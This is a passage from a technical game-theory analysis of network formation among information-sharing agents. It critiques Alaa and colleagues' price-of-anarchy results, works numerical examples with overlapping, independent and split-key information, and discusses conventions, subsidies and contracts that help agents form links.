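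Alaa and colleagues suggest that overlap lowers the price of anarchy as well as its bound. They reason that more overlap reduces the highest possible welfare but not the welfare of the empty network. This is correct if the empty network is an equilibrium both with and without the overlap, as it is at c = 0.5. At c = 0.3, though, overlap raises the price of anarchy from 1 to 2.31. Without overlap, a first link gives the agent that forms it a benefit of 0.405, which exceeds the linking cost of 0.3, so the empty network is not an equilibrium and all ten agents end up connected. With half of each unit in common, the benefit is only 0.223, so no agent forms a first link. The empty network is then an equilibrium, with a welfare of 6.93 when 16.02 is possible.

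A designer therefore cannot assume that agents with similar information lose less by acting separately. Overlap reduces how much they can lose, but it also makes the first links harder to justify, and at some linking costs the second effect is much larger.

### Maximum information loss

A single agent can do badly even when social welfare is high, so Alaa and colleagues define the *maximum information loss*. This is the largest difference, over all agents, between the most and the least information an agent holds across equilibria. In the middle region, it is at most the joint entropy of all agents minus the smallest amount of information that any agent starts with. They prove that it is zero in the other two regions.

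For ten agents with independent units, the loss is at most 9 units per agent. The loss reaches this limit at c = 0.5, where a star and the empty network are both equilibria. The star gives each agent 10 units, and the empty network leaves each with 1. If the agents have half of each unit in common, the loss at the same cost is 4.5 units per agent.

The maximum information loss excludes linking costs. At c = 1.7, it is still 9 units without overlap, but the price of anarchy is only 1.25 because the cost of nine links offsets most of the star's value. An operator that cares about what each agent knows, perhaps because errors are costly to its customers, might prefer to measure information loss, while one that pays for the links would look at the price of anarchy.

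A maximum information loss of zero can also be misleading, because the measure compares equilibria with each other and not with the planner's network. At c = 1.75, the empty network is the only equilibrium, so the loss is zero by definition. But a planner would build the star, which would give every agent 9 more units.

### Losses when links are expensive

That last case contradicts another result. Alaa and colleagues state that the price of anarchy is 1 throughout the isolated region. They argue that any agent that formed a link there would lose by it, so the best possible network is the empty one. The agent would lose, but the conclusion does not follow, because the proof omits the gain to the agent at the other end of the link, which gets the information without bearing the linking cost.

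The two-agent game with independent information shows the error. Both of its thresholds are 0.405, so c = 0.5 is in the isolated region. But by the paper's own definitions, the price of anarchy at this value is 1.22, because one link would raise welfare from 1.386 to 1.697. The planner would link the two agents for any c up to 0.811, twice the threshold.

The three-agent example has the same problem. When the second and third agents hold the same 4 units, Alaa and colleagues describe the network as robust to efficiency loss at every linking cost, because there is no middle region. But at c = 0.7, just above the threshold of 0.69, no agent forms a link, and welfare is 5.01. A link between the first agent and one of the others would raise welfare to 5.51, so the price of anarchy is 1.10.

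The model's definitions also imply that the price of anarchy in this region is always below 2. Any connected group in the planner's network needs at least one link for every member but one, and each member gains at most c from belonging to the group, since c is above the upper threshold. The gains of all members but one therefore cannot exceed the cost of the links, so the group's net gain is at most the remaining member's gain. That gain cannot exceed the value of the information the other members started with. The total net gain over all groups is therefore less than the welfare of the isolated agents, which means that welfare in the planner's network is less than twice theirs.

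For ten agents with f(x) = ln(1 + x), the loss is even smaller. Just above the upper threshold, the price of anarchy is about 1.25 without overlap and 1.17 with half of each unit in common. It reaches 1 when c passes 1.89 without overlap and 1.31 with this overlap, because even a planner would then form no links.

The error therefore matters more for the remedy than for the size of the loss. Some links that agents refuse to form are worth having, and sharing their cost between the two agents they connect could be enough to get them built. A designer who relied on the original result would wrongly conclude that none of these links are worth having.

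### Disputes over who pays when links are cheap

Alaa and colleagues again find a price of anarchy of 1 in the connected region, which is correct for pure equilibria. Every pure equilibrium in the region connects all agents with n − 1 links, so welfare is n × f(H of all agents) − (n − 1)c, no matter which agents bear the linking costs. A planner can't do better, because at these costs connecting a disconnected network always raises welfare.

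Each agent would rather let another agent pay for a link. In the two-agent game at c = 0.2, the agent that pays ends up with 0.899 and the other with 1.099. Both pure equilibria are efficient, but each agent prefers a different one, and they choose at the same time. This is a two-agent version of the *volunteer's dilemma*, in which everyone benefits if somebody bears a cost, but everyone hopes somebody else will.

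In the mixed equilibrium, each agent links with a probability p that makes the other indifferent between linking and not linking. A link by A is useful only if B does not form one, so its expected benefit to A is (1 − p) × 0.405. This equals the cost of 0.2 when p is 0.51. Since A is then indifferent, it can also link with probability 0.51, which makes B indifferent.

Social welfare in this equilibrium averages 1.797, compared with 1.997 when exactly one agent links, so the price of anarchy is 1.11. About three-quarters of the loss comes from the 24% of cases in which neither agent links, and the rest from the 26% in which both do.

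With mixed equilibria included, the price of anarchy in the two-agent game is above 1 at every linking cost up to 0.811:

| Linking cost | Worst equilibrium | Its welfare | Highest possible welfare | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | each links with probability 0.75 | 1.997 | 2.097 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | each links with probability 0.51 | 1.797 | 1.997 | 1.11 |
| 0.4 | each links with probability 0.01 | 1.397 | 1.797 | 1.29 |
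| 0.5 | empty network | 1.386 | 1.697 | 1.22 |
| 0.7 | empty network | 1.386 | 1.497 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | empty network | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1 |

The results of Alaa and colleagues give a price of anarchy of 1 in every row, because with two agents the thresholds coincide, which leaves no middle region, and they find no loss in the other two regions. The general bound is 1.58 for this game, and it holds. The loss peaks at the threshold of 0.405, where an agent has almost no reason to form a link but the link would still be worth a great deal to the pair.

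Alaa and colleagues miss these equilibria because of a gap in their proof that a pure equilibrium always exists. They start from Nash's theorem, which guarantees that a game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. They then try to rule out the mixed ones. If an agent links with some probability, a small increase in that probability changes its payoff in proportion. They argue that the agent should link for certain if its payoff rises and never link if its payoff falls. They leave out the case in which the payoff does not change, as happens at 0.51.

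The gap does not make the theorem false. Haller and colleagues give a sound proof for values that add up. They start from the empty network and add links one at a time, each benefiting its buyer. Every new link makes the existing links more valuable, so no agent wants to drop one, and the process ends after at most n − 1 links. The claim that existing links become more valuable fails when f flattens, because an agent that gets new information through one link may no longer need another.

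A different argument covers most cases. If all agents, or all but one, would pay c for everything the group knows, it is an equilibrium for them each to pay for one link to the same centre. If c is above the upper threshold, the empty network is an equilibrium. One of these two cases always applies when all agents start with the same amount of information, as in the two-agent and ten-agent examples. A further proof is needed for groups in which several agents already know almost everything.

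Equal linking costs do not guarantee a pure equilibrium if links are unreliable. In an example from Haller and colleagues, four agents pay 0.95 per link, and each link works only with a certain probability. Agent 1 wants a link to agent 2 only if agent 2 has one to agent 3, whose information is the most valuable. But once agent 1 adds that link, agent 2 has a second route to agent 3. The value of agent 2's own link to agent 3 falls from 0.9501 to 0.9492, slightly less than it costs, so agent 2 drops it. Agent 1 then drops its link to agent 2, which makes agent 2 want its link to agent 3 again, so no pure equilibrium exists. Only a mixed equilibrium can exist, and Haller and colleagues noted in 2005 that research on network formation had not yet considered mixed equilibria.

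A mixed equilibrium can describe agents that never randomise, which matters because few companies would program an agent to toss a coin over whether to buy a link. Suppose each agent's linking cost varies slightly from day to day in a way that the other can't see. Each agent can then follow a fixed rule, linking only when its own cost is low enough. Its choices look random to the other agent, and the probabilities come out close to those of the mixed equilibrium.

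The mixed equilibrium is also the only equilibrium of the two-agent game in which both agents use the same strategy. Two identical agents that cannot communicate, such as copies of one language model, have no obvious way to choose between the equilibrium where A pays the linking cost and the one where B does.

A convention about who pays the linking cost would solve the problem without making either agent worse off. In the mixed equilibrium at c = 0.2, each agent gets 0.899 on average, the same as the paying agent gets in a pure equilibrium. If the agent whose name comes first in the alphabet always paid, that agent would still get 0.899 and the other would gain 0.2.

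Differences in what the agents know can settle who pays for a link, as a convention would. If A holds 3 independent units and B holds 1, a link is worth 0.223 to A and 0.916 to B. When the linking cost c is between those values, only B will pay, so the only equilibrium is the efficient one. When c is below 0.223, each agent would pay if the other did not, so who pays is again unsettled.

In larger groups, a dispute over one link may matter very little. Suppose ten agents with independent units form two centre-paid stars of five at c = 0.05, and each centre links to the other with probability 0.92. This is an equilibrium with a price of anarchy of only 1.004, because the centres almost always connect and a duplicate link wastes only 0.05. Other mixed equilibria may be worse, but none can exceed the general bound of 3.46.

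## Proofs for unequal linking costs and for agents that produce information

The results so far rely on two assumptions, that every link costs the same and that every agent starts with a fixed amount of information. Neither is likely to hold among real agents. A provider of satellite images may charge more for access than a provider of weather reports, and an agent that lacks a fact can often look it up instead of asking a peer. Alaa and colleagues drop these assumptions one at a time.

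### When some agents cost more to reach

Suppose a link to agent j costs c_j, whoever pays for it, and the other rules stay the same. In the connected region, every agent's information is now worth more than a link to that agent costs, even to someone who has all the rest:

c_j < f(H of all agents) − f(H of all agents but j), for every agent j.

Every pure equilibrium in this region still connects all n agents with n − 1 links, but some sets of links now cost more than others. The lowest-cost solution is a star in which every other agent links to the agent with the lowest c_j. This star is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

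In the worst equilibrium, the agents form a line from the cheapest to link to to the most expensive, and each pays for a link to the next. Every agent except the cheapest therefore receives exactly one link. No agent can save money by switching its link, because every agent further down the line costs at least as much to link to as the next one.

No pure equilibrium can cost more than this line. Suppose A pays for a link to B, which is not the cheapest agent. Cutting that link would split the network in two. If the cheapest agent were in B's part, A would link to it instead, so it must be in A's part. If C also paid for a link to B, the cheapest agent would have to be in C's part too. But A and C are on separate branches, so it can't be in both. Each agent other than the cheapest can therefore receive at most one link, which gives the formula of Alaa and colleagues:

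price of anarchy = [n × f(H of all agents) − (n − 1) × lowest c_j] / [n × f(H of all agents) − (sum of all c_j except the lowest)].

Take three agents with 1 unit each, f(x) = ln(1 + x), and linking costs of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.14 for agents 1, 2 and 3.

| | No overlap | Agents 2 and 3 share half a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint entropy | 3 | 2.5 |
| Highest welfare (links cost 0.10) | 4.059 | 3.658 |
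| Welfare of worst equilibrium (links cost 0.22) | 3.939 | 3.538 |
| Loss | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Price of anarchy | 1.030 | 1.034 |

Alaa and colleagues prove that if each agent's own amount of information stays fixed, more overlap raises the price of anarchy throughout the connected region. They conclude that overlap makes anarchy more costly, but the loss is the difference in cost between two sets of links, and overlap does not change those costs. The ratio rises because the same loss of 0.12 is a larger share of a smaller total.

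A moderate overlap makes the price of anarchy slightly worse, but more overlap shrinks the region where the theorem applies. Without overlap, agent 3's information is worth 0.288 to the other agents when they already have everything else. With half a unit of overlap, it is worth only 0.154. Once the overlap passes about 0.55 units, a link to agent 3 is not worth its cost of 0.14, so the line is no longer an equilibrium and the price of anarchy drops to about 1.01. Above 0.75 units, a link to agent 2 is not worth its cost of 0.08 either. Agents 2 and 3 then both link to agent 1, and the loss disappears because nobody forms the expensive links that caused it.

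In this region, the price of anarchy is below n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three agents and 1.11 for ten. Each agent's information has some value to someone who already has all the rest. Because overlap counts once and f flattens, these values add up to at most f(H of all agents), which is one agent's full benefit. Links cost less than these values, so even in the worst equilibrium the agents together spend less than one agent's full benefit on links.

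Unequal costs also break the ties that ruled out most networks as strict equilibria when all links cost the same. The line and the star around the agent that is cheapest to link to are both strict, because switching to another agent would cost more. *Partner Heterogeneity Increases the Set of Strict Nash Networks* reports substantially more strict equilibria when the cost of a link depends on the partner.

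### Games without a pure equilibrium

Outside the connected region, a pure equilibrium may not exist, although Alaa and colleagues state that one always does. Billand, Bravard and Sarangi construct a counterexample in *Existence of Nash Networks and Partner Heterogeneity* (2011), where the cost of a link depends on the partner. They also prove that a pure equilibrium exists if additional information never becomes less valuable as an agent gains more of it, and if an added cost never lowers an agent's payoff by more when its benefits are higher. A benefit function that flattens fails the first condition.

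The problem can arise in the model of Alaa and colleagues with only three agents. Suppose A and B hold 1 independent unit each and C holds 10, with f(x) = ln(1 + x). A link to A or B costs 0.8, and a link to C costs 1.6. C never pays for a link, because it could gain at most 0.17. Starting from the empty network, A links to C, paying 1.6 for information worth 1.79 to it. B can then reach everyone by linking to A for 0.8. But this link also gives A B's unit, so C's information is now worth only 1.47 to A, and A drops its link to C. B is then paying 0.8 for one unit worth 0.41 and does better by switching to C. A then links to B, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed. No other set of links is stable either.

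Only mixed equilibria remain in such a game. The general bound from the equal-cost case still applies to them, and here it is 2.03.

Alaa and colleagues also make the isolated region too large when costs differ. By their condition, three agents with 1 unit each would form no links at a cost of 0.3, because the third unit adds only 0.288. But an agent with no links would gain 0.405 from its first link, so it would form one. To rule out links, the cost has to exceed the upper threshold from the equal-cost case, which is 0.693 here.

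### The law of the few

In many groups, most people get most of their information from a small minority. *The Law of the Few* (Galeotti and Goyal, 2010) names this pattern and shows that it can arise among identical individuals. The working version (Galeotti and Goyal, 2008) cites a study of 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about 20% of whom were opinion leaders, and a study of an online forum for Java programmers, where about 55% of 13,739 users asked questions and never answered any.

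In their model, each agent chooses which links to form and how much information to produce, at a cost of k per unit. For an AI agent, producing information could mean running searches or buying data. The information adds up without overlap, but agents do not relay it, so a link brings only what the other agent has produced itself. The payoff is

f(own output + output of directly linked agents) − k × (own output) − c × (number of links it pays for).

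An agent on its own would keep producing until the next unit was worth only its cost, k. With f(x) = ln(1 + x) and k = 0.1, it would stop at 9 units, for a total cost of 0.9. If a link costs more than 0.9, every agent produces 9 units and nobody forms a link. If a link costs less, the agents in any strict equilibrium produce 9 units in total. A few hubs produce all of them, and every other agent pays for a link to each hub.

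If A prefers linking to B over producing what B produces itself, every other agent has the same reason to be linked to B. All producers are therefore linked to one another, so each has access to the group's entire output and stops producing when the total reaches 9. At c = 0.2, linking to a producer is worthwhile only if it makes more than 2 units. A total of 9 units allows at most four such producers, regardless of the group's size.

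Goyal (2018) points out in *Heterogeneity and Networks* that being a hub can be a burden or an advantage. With ten agents and a linking cost of c = 0.2, a single hub spends 0.9 on production, while each of the others spends 0.2 on a link. If four hubs produce 2.25 units each, a hub spends an average of 0.525 on production and links to other hubs, while every other agent spends 0.8 on four links. Four hubs also require 30 links instead of 9, which reduces social welfare from 20.33 to 16.13 without giving anyone more information.

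Galeotti and Goyal prove that if one agent has a slightly lower cost of producing information than the others, and linking costs are low enough, that agent is the only hub in every strict equilibrium. The others produce little or no information. A slightly better search tool could therefore make one AI agent the main source of information for a large group, even if the agents are otherwise identical. *Connectors and Influencers* (Choi, Goyal and Moisan, 2019) tests a related prediction with human subjects.

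### Who produces when agents relay information

Alaa and colleagues let agents pass on what they receive, and compare two extremes. In one, the agents' information overlaps fully, so a group knows only as much as its best-informed member. This happens, for example, when several agents read the same document from the beginning and differ only in how far they get. If c is below the cost of producing the full amount alone, exactly one agent produces in every equilibrium, because any agent that produced less would add nothing and would do better to save the cost. In the example, one agent produces all 9 units and each of the others pays for one link.

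With independent information, the total is still 9 units, but the agents can divide the work in many ways. All ten could produce 0.9 units each in a star where the outer agents pay for the links. Each link brings an outer agent 8.1 units, which would cost 0.81 to produce but cost only 0.2 to get through the link. The same division works in larger groups, so 100% of the agents can produce, however large the group.

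However, it matters who pays for the links. If the centre paid, each link would bring it only 0.9 units, which it could produce for 0.09, so it would drop the links. The formula in the theorem of Alaa and colleagues would wrongly accept this star, because it compares c with the cost of producing everything the other agents have made. Galeotti and Goyal had already stated the correct condition in 2008: each link must bring the agent information that would cost at least c to produce and that it can't get through its other links.

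Alaa and colleagues conclude that the law of the few fails when information does not overlap, but the original law also assumes no overlap. The difference comes from relaying, because an agent that produces very little can still be worth linking to for what it passes on. Overlap then determines whether agents can divide the work.

Equilibria in which everyone produces are also fragile. If one agent's production cost falls from 0.1 to 0.099, it keeps producing until the group has 9.1 units. The others stop once the group has 9, so the agent with the lower cost produces everything. Galeotti and Goyal show that slight differences in production and linking costs can leave one producer and one *connector*, an agent that produces nothing but relays the producer's information to everyone else.

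*Production and Network Formation Games with Content Heterogeneity* (2011) studies a case between the two extremes, in which users produce varied content. The upper limit on the number of core users grows with the size of the group, but more slowly. In *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks* (2026), a similar structure arises because agents choose links that improve their position in the network, so a concentrated network does not prove that its hubs produce the information.

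### Too little information

An agent that decides how much to produce ignores what the information is worth to others. The planner counts the benefit to all n agents and keeps producing until n times the value of the next unit equals k, the cost per unit. With ten agents, k = 0.1 and f(x) = ln(1 + x), the planner chooses 99 units instead of 9. The extra 90 units would cost 9 and bring the group 23.03 in benefits.

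At c = 0.2, social welfare is 20.33 in every pure equilibrium and 34.35 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1.69. Overlap changes who produces information, but the price of anarchy is the same for independent and fully overlapping information because the agents stop at 9 units and form nine links in both cases. The price of stability is also 1.69, so the group would not gain by coordinating on a different equilibrium.

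The loss depends on the linking cost:

| Linking cost, ten agents | Links at equilibrium | Welfare at equilibrium | Highest welfare | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 20.33 | 34.35 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 17.63 | 31.65 | 1.80 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 14.03 | 25.35 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 14.03 | 18.15 | 1.29 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 14.03 | 14.03 | 1 |

The ratio peaks at 2.00 when c is 0.9, the cost of producing 9 units alone. Above that cost, the agents form too few links and also produce too little for one another. Once c passes 2.46, even a planner would leave them unlinked.

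If agents do not relay information, the loss can be larger. The equilibrium with four hubs has a welfare of 16.13, so the price of anarchy at c = 0.2 is at least 2.13.

With this benefit function, the price of anarchy grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of agents. At c = 0.2 with relaying, it is 2.73 for 100 agents and 3.81 for 1,000. The agents still produce 9 units in total in both cases, while the planner would produce 999 and 9,999 respectively. The general bound for agents with fixed information does not limit this loss, because it compares equilibria with the best use of information that already exists.

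The problem persists when agents value information differently. In *Local Public Goods with Weighted Link Formation*, Kinateder and Merlino (2022) let agents differ in this way and buy partial access to one another. They focus on equilibria in which agents form any link that would not leave them worse off. When these agents form a network, total production equals what the agent with the greatest demand for information would produce alone, so adding agents with the same or lower demand does not increase the total.

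That limit depends on each unit costing the same to produce. Galeotti and Goyal also consider costs that rise as an agent spends more effort on production and links. In their example with a linking cost of 0.1, output rises from about 1.4 units with four agents to about 1.6 with five, because the agents share the work. By the same formulas, a planner would have five agents produce about 4.3 units.

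Agents don't under-produce information when all they need is a single fact. Galeotti and Goyal study a version in which each agent either finds the information or does not, and a second copy has no value. If finding it is worth the cost to one agent, and a link costs less than finding it, one agent finds it and the others link to that agent, which is also what a planner would choose. Under-production is therefore more likely in open-ended research, where further effort would keep improving the answer, than in looking up a price.

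Charging for access may not increase production. Galeotti and Goyal point out that the equilibria stay the same if the linking cost is a payment to the agent at the other end, since a fixed fee does not depend on how much that agent produces. The payment does change social welfare, because the money stays within the group. In the three-agent example with unequal costs, the loss of 0.12 disappears. In the production example, the price of anarchy falls only from 1.69 to 1.63, because the group still has 9 units instead of 99.

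Payment per unit would work better. Suppose one of the ten agents produces all the information, and each of the other nine pays it 0.01 per unit. At 99 units, the next unit is worth 0.01 to the producer and brings in 0.09 in payments, which together equal its cost of 0.1. The producer therefore chooses 99 units, and every agent is better off than in the original equilibrium.

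## Proofs for information that is worth more in combination

In every model so far, an agent that already has a lot of information gains no more from the next piece than an agent that has little. But half of a password is useful only to an agent that has the other half.

As the exclusive-or example showed, joint entropy cannot represent information that is worth more in combination, because it treats two halves of a password like any two unrelated bits. A benefit function f that gets steeper as entropy increases would not help, since it would give both pairs the same bonus.

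### Value for a particular decision

In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) measure information by how much it improves a decision. An agent must make a choice whose payoff depends on something uncertain. The value of a piece of information is the agent's expected payoff if it sees that piece, updates its beliefs and then makes the best choice.

In their version of the exclusive-or example, the agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether two random bits differ. Learning one bit adds nothing to the agent's expected earnings, since its guess is still right only half the time, and learning the second adds 0.5.

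The same two bits can have a different relationship in another task:

| Task | Expected reward with neither bit | With one bit | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name either bit, for 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Name both bits, for 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Say whether the bits differ, for 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The joint entropy is 2 bits in every row, but the value of the second bit differs by task. In the first task it adds no value, in the second it adds as much as the first bit, and in the third it adds all the value. Whether information is synergistic therefore depends on the task as well as on the facts.

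*When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) uses a stricter definition. Two signals, or pieces of information, are complements if having one makes the other more valuable in every decision problem, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable in every decision problem. Two copies of one fact are substitutes under this definition. The two random bits are complements if every decision depends only on whether they differ, and otherwise they are neither.

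Chen and Waggoner define substitutes and complements for one decision problem at a time. Signals are substitutes if a signal never adds more value to a larger collection than to a smaller one, and complements if it never adds less. In their example, a barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close.

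Their definitions come in three strengths. *Weak* substitutes must satisfy the condition only for whole signals. *Moderate* substitutes must also satisfy it when an agent has only part of a signal, such as a summary, and *strong* substitutes must satisfy it even when that part is noisy.

The difference matters when agents pass on summaries. Suppose two agents have read the same briefing and each also has half of a key. A third agent can earn 1.2 for answering a yes-or-no question about the briefing and 1 for answering another that needs the whole key. Either agent's information is worth 0.6 to the third agent alone and adds 0.5 to the other's, so the two are weak substitutes. But if the second agent passes on only its half of the key, that half is worth nothing alone and 0.5 once the third agent has the first agent's information.

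Complements can also delay sharing. In a prediction market, traders earn money by improving a shared forecast. Chen and Waggoner prove that traders whose signals are strong substitutes reveal them immediately in every equilibrium, while traders whose signals are strong complements wait as long as possible. A trader that reveals the first half of a key improves the forecast little and leaves the larger reward to whoever reveals the second half.

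### The split-key game

Suppose three agents each hold one share of a key. The complete key is worth 10 to each agent, and one or two shares are worth nothing. The other rules are the same as in the two-way flow model, and the linking cost c is 6.

In the empty network, every agent has a payoff of 0. An agent that bought one link would pay 6 for a second share it could not use. Buying both links would cost 12 and give it a key worth 10. No agent gains by forming links, so the empty network is an equilibrium.

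If A and B each pay for a link to C, all three get the key. A and B then each have a payoff of 4 and C has 10, so social welfare is 18. This star is also an equilibrium, since A or B would lose 4 by dropping its link. No network has higher welfare, because connecting three agents takes at least two links. The price of stability is therefore 1, but the price of anarchy is 18 divided by 0, which is unbounded.

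Now suppose each agent also has a fact worth 1 to itself and nothing to the others. No agent has a reason to choose differently, but the price of anarchy falls to 21/3, or 7. If the fact were worth 10, the price of anarchy would be 1.6. The agents lose 18 in all three cases.

In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) show that this sensitivity is general. In one of their examples, tripling one player's payoffs does not change the equilibrium but raises the price of anarchy from 1.5 to 1.625. They propose multiplying the agents' gains over a fixed baseline instead of adding their payoffs, which makes the ratio independent of each agent's units. That measure requires every gain to be positive, so it does not help when the empty network gives everyone a gain of 0. If companies measure their agents' payoffs in money, the units are comparable,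 and the loss of 18 is more informative than the ratio.

A ratio of 7 for three agents is possible only because of synergy. Without synergy, all the information together is worth at most the sum of what each piece is worth alone, so the general bound for redundant information never exceeds the number of agents.

The cause of the loss depends on the linking cost. Below 5, one agent will buy both links, so every pure equilibrium is efficient. Between 5 and 10, the agents can fail to coordinate. Between 10 and 15, no agent will pay for even one link, although two links cost less than the 30 that the key is worth to the three agents together. The empty network is then the only equilibrium, so the price of stability is also unbounded. *The Game-Theoretic Formation of Interconnections Between Networks* (2016) gives a similar example in which agents build links between two existing networks. Every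 equilibrium has a welfare of 0, although a better network exists.

Coordination gets harder as the number of shares grows. If ten agents each hold one share and c is still 6, eight of the nine necessary links must exist before any agent gains by buying one. With three agents, A should pay for its link to C if it thinks B is at least 60% likely to do the same. With ten, an outer agent needs all eight other outer agents to pay, so if they decide independently, each must be about 94% likely to pay.

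The agents must also be able to use the key once they have all the shares. Groups of language models sometimes fail to combine facts that their members hold separately. If the three agents succeeded less than 60% of the time, a link costing 6 would not be worth buying even in the star.

### Vetta's bound and why links escape it

A well-known theorem from *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies* (Vetta, 2002) limits the price of anarchy to 2 in many games with diminishing returns, which Vetta called *valid utility games*. In these games, an agent never reduces social welfare by taking part, but it adds less when more agents are already taking part. Each agent's payoff is at least what it adds to welfare, and the payoffs together do not exceed welfare.

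The proof of the bound starts from any equilibrium, where no agent gains by switching alone to the choice it would make in the best outcome. Each agent's current payoff is therefore at least what that choice would add to welfare. Because returns diminish, these additions sum to at least what the group would gain if all the best choices were added to the current ones. That gain is at least the best welfare minus the current welfare. Current welfare is at least the sum of current payoffs, so it is at least half of the best welfare.

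*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) uses the theorem to show that the price of anarchy is 2 in a game about competition with generative AI. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives an example where equilibrium welfare is 1 and the best possible welfare is 2, so the bound cannot be lower. It also proves that the worst case is still 2 when agents give some weight to one another's payoffs.

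Linking games do not meet Vetta's conditions, even when information is redundant. Suppose ten agents each have 1 unit of information, half of which is common to all of them, with f(x) = ln(1 + x) and c = 0.5. They have formed two separate groups of five, and an agent that has not paid for any links buys one that joins the groups. Its payoff is 1.37, which is less than the 4.36 its link adds to social welfare, because the other nine agents also gain information through the link.

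Additional links need not bring diminishing returns either. With three such agents, the first link raises the group's total benefit by 0.45 and the second raises it by 0.77. The first link connects two single agents, while the second connects a single agent to a pair and so informs more agents. This outweighs the diminishing benefit that each agent gets from more information. This is how the price of anarchy for ten agents with half of each unit in common could reach 2.05 at c = 0.5.

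Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2013), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, describe a version of Vetta's theorem for agents that receive only a fraction of what they add. If that fraction is a half, the bound rises from 2 to 3. But this version still requires diminishing returns, and they point out that the worst equilibrium may otherwise fall below any fixed share of the best welfare. The split-key game doesn't have diminishing returns, and its agents don't always receive all that they add. In the star, welfare would fall from 18 to −6 without A's link, so A adds 24 but receives only 4, or a sixth.

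### Links that make other links more or less useful

In the split-key game, B's link to C raises the value of A's link to C from 0 to 10. Once both links exist, a link between A and B is worth nothing. The links are complements until all the agents are connected and substitutes after that.

Celis and Mousavifar (2017), in *A Model for Information Networks*, find both effects in a model inspired by online networks such as Twitter. An agent pays for each connection and gains from every agent it can reach. Adding one link can make another worth adding or worth dropping, depending on the rest of the network. This rules out standard methods for analysing the model, but they prove that the network eventually becomes stable if agents reconsider one randomly chosen link at a time and information can travel any distance.

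In that model, a network is an equilibrium whenever no agent would gain by adding or dropping a single link. With synergistic information, a network can pass this test without being an equilibrium. When c is 4 in the split-key game, no single link is worth buying in the empty network, but buying both links gives an agent a benefit of 10 at a cost of 8. Agents that considered only one link at a time would stay in the empty network at any positive cost, including costs at which fully rational agents would connect.

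Links can also affect other choices, such as how hard to work. In *Games on Endogenous Networks* (Sadler and Golub, 2022), players choose both their links and how much effort to make. Suppose each player's effort benefits its neighbours. If links make effort more rewarding, stable networks are hierarchies in which the best-connected players work hardest. If they make it less rewarding, players mostly link to others who work about as hard as they do.

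Sadler and Golub use the second case to interpret an experiment at the US Air Force Academy. Researchers put weaker students in groups with more strong students, expecting the weaker students to do better. Instead, the weaker students did worse by about as much as they had been expected to improve, because friendships between weak and strong students were much less likely to form than in randomly assigned groups. An operator that groups agents with complementary information likewise cannot assume they will form the links they need.

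### Overlap, independence and synergy compared

The three types of information are easiest to compare if the group's combined information is worth 10 to each agent in every case. Each of three agents starts with all of it under full overlap, a third of it when the information is independent, and one share of the key when it is synergistic. The values of the independent thirds add up. The lower part of the table gives the price of anarchy and then the price of stability, counting only pure equilibria.

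| | Full overlap | Independent | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an agent's own information | 10 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Welfare of the empty network | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| c = 4 | 1 / 1 | 2.2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| c = 6 | 1 / 1 | 1.8 / 1 | unbounded / 1 |
| c = 8 | 1 / 1 | 1.4 / 1.4 | unbounded / 1 |
| c = 12 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | unbounded / unbounded |

Synergy increases the loss only at some linking costs. At c = 4, an agent in the empty network can form both links for 8. With synergistic information, this gives it a key worth 10, so it forms them. With independent information, it would gain only 6.67, so the empty network persists. Synergy causes the greater loss once the linking cost is so high that no agent would gain by collecting all the shares alone.

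### Escaping the empty network

When information is independent or redundant, splitting the cost of a worthwhile link between the two agents it connects can be enough to get it built. This fails in the split-key game because a link between A and B gives neither of them a usable key, so they would not form it even at a cost of 3 each. An agreement has to cover all the necessary links.

A conditional commitment can do this. At c = 6, A and B could each promise to pay for a link to C if the other does too. An agent that promises this loses nothing if the other refuses and gets a payoff of 4 if the other accepts. Each agent would still prefer to be C, which gets the key for free. A contract among all three could settle this by splitting the cost, leaving each with a payoff of 6. No agent could get the key without signing, because the others need its share. For the same reason, the last agent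 to sign could hold out for most of the total gain of 18.

The outcome is also efficient if the agents choose in turn, each can see the earlier links, and nobody can cancel them. If A goes first and buys nothing, B can buy a link knowing that C will then gain 4 by buying the last one. The agent that goes first therefore pays nothing.

Joint moves have a similar effect. The empty network is not a strong Nash equilibrium at c = 6, because A and B would both gain by linking to C together. With ten shares, nine agents would have to move together if each bought one link. Six would be enough if they could split the nine links' total cost of 54.

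*Network Creation Games with Disconnected Equilibria* (Brandes, Hoefer and Nick, 2008) finds a large benefit from letting agents change their links together, even when information is not worth more in combination. It changes Fabrikant's game so that being cut off from another agent has a finite cost. If that cost is 101, a link costs 100 and there are ten agents, the empty network is an equilibrium. Its total cost is 9,090, compared with 1,062 for a star. The paper proves that the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the number of agents, but is at most 4 for strong equilibria.

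Bachrach and colleagues show more generally that if each agent receives at least what it adds to welfare, and taking part never lowers welfare, strong equilibria achieve at least half of the best possible welfare, even without diminishing returns. But many games have no strong equilibrium, and Bachrach and colleagues know of no learning method that reliably leads groups to such outcomes. The split-key star is a strong equilibrium at c = 6, but the agents still need some way to agree on it.

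An operator could instead pay for the first link. If it covers A's link to C, B gains 4 by buying the second. A would then keep its link even at the full price of 6, so the subsidy can end. With ten agents, the operator would have to cover eight links, at a cost of 48. Promising to refund A if B does not link could be cheaper, since the operator pays nothing if B does link. With three agents, the operator could also cut the price of every link to just under 5. One agent would then buy both links, for a total subsidy of slightly more than 2.

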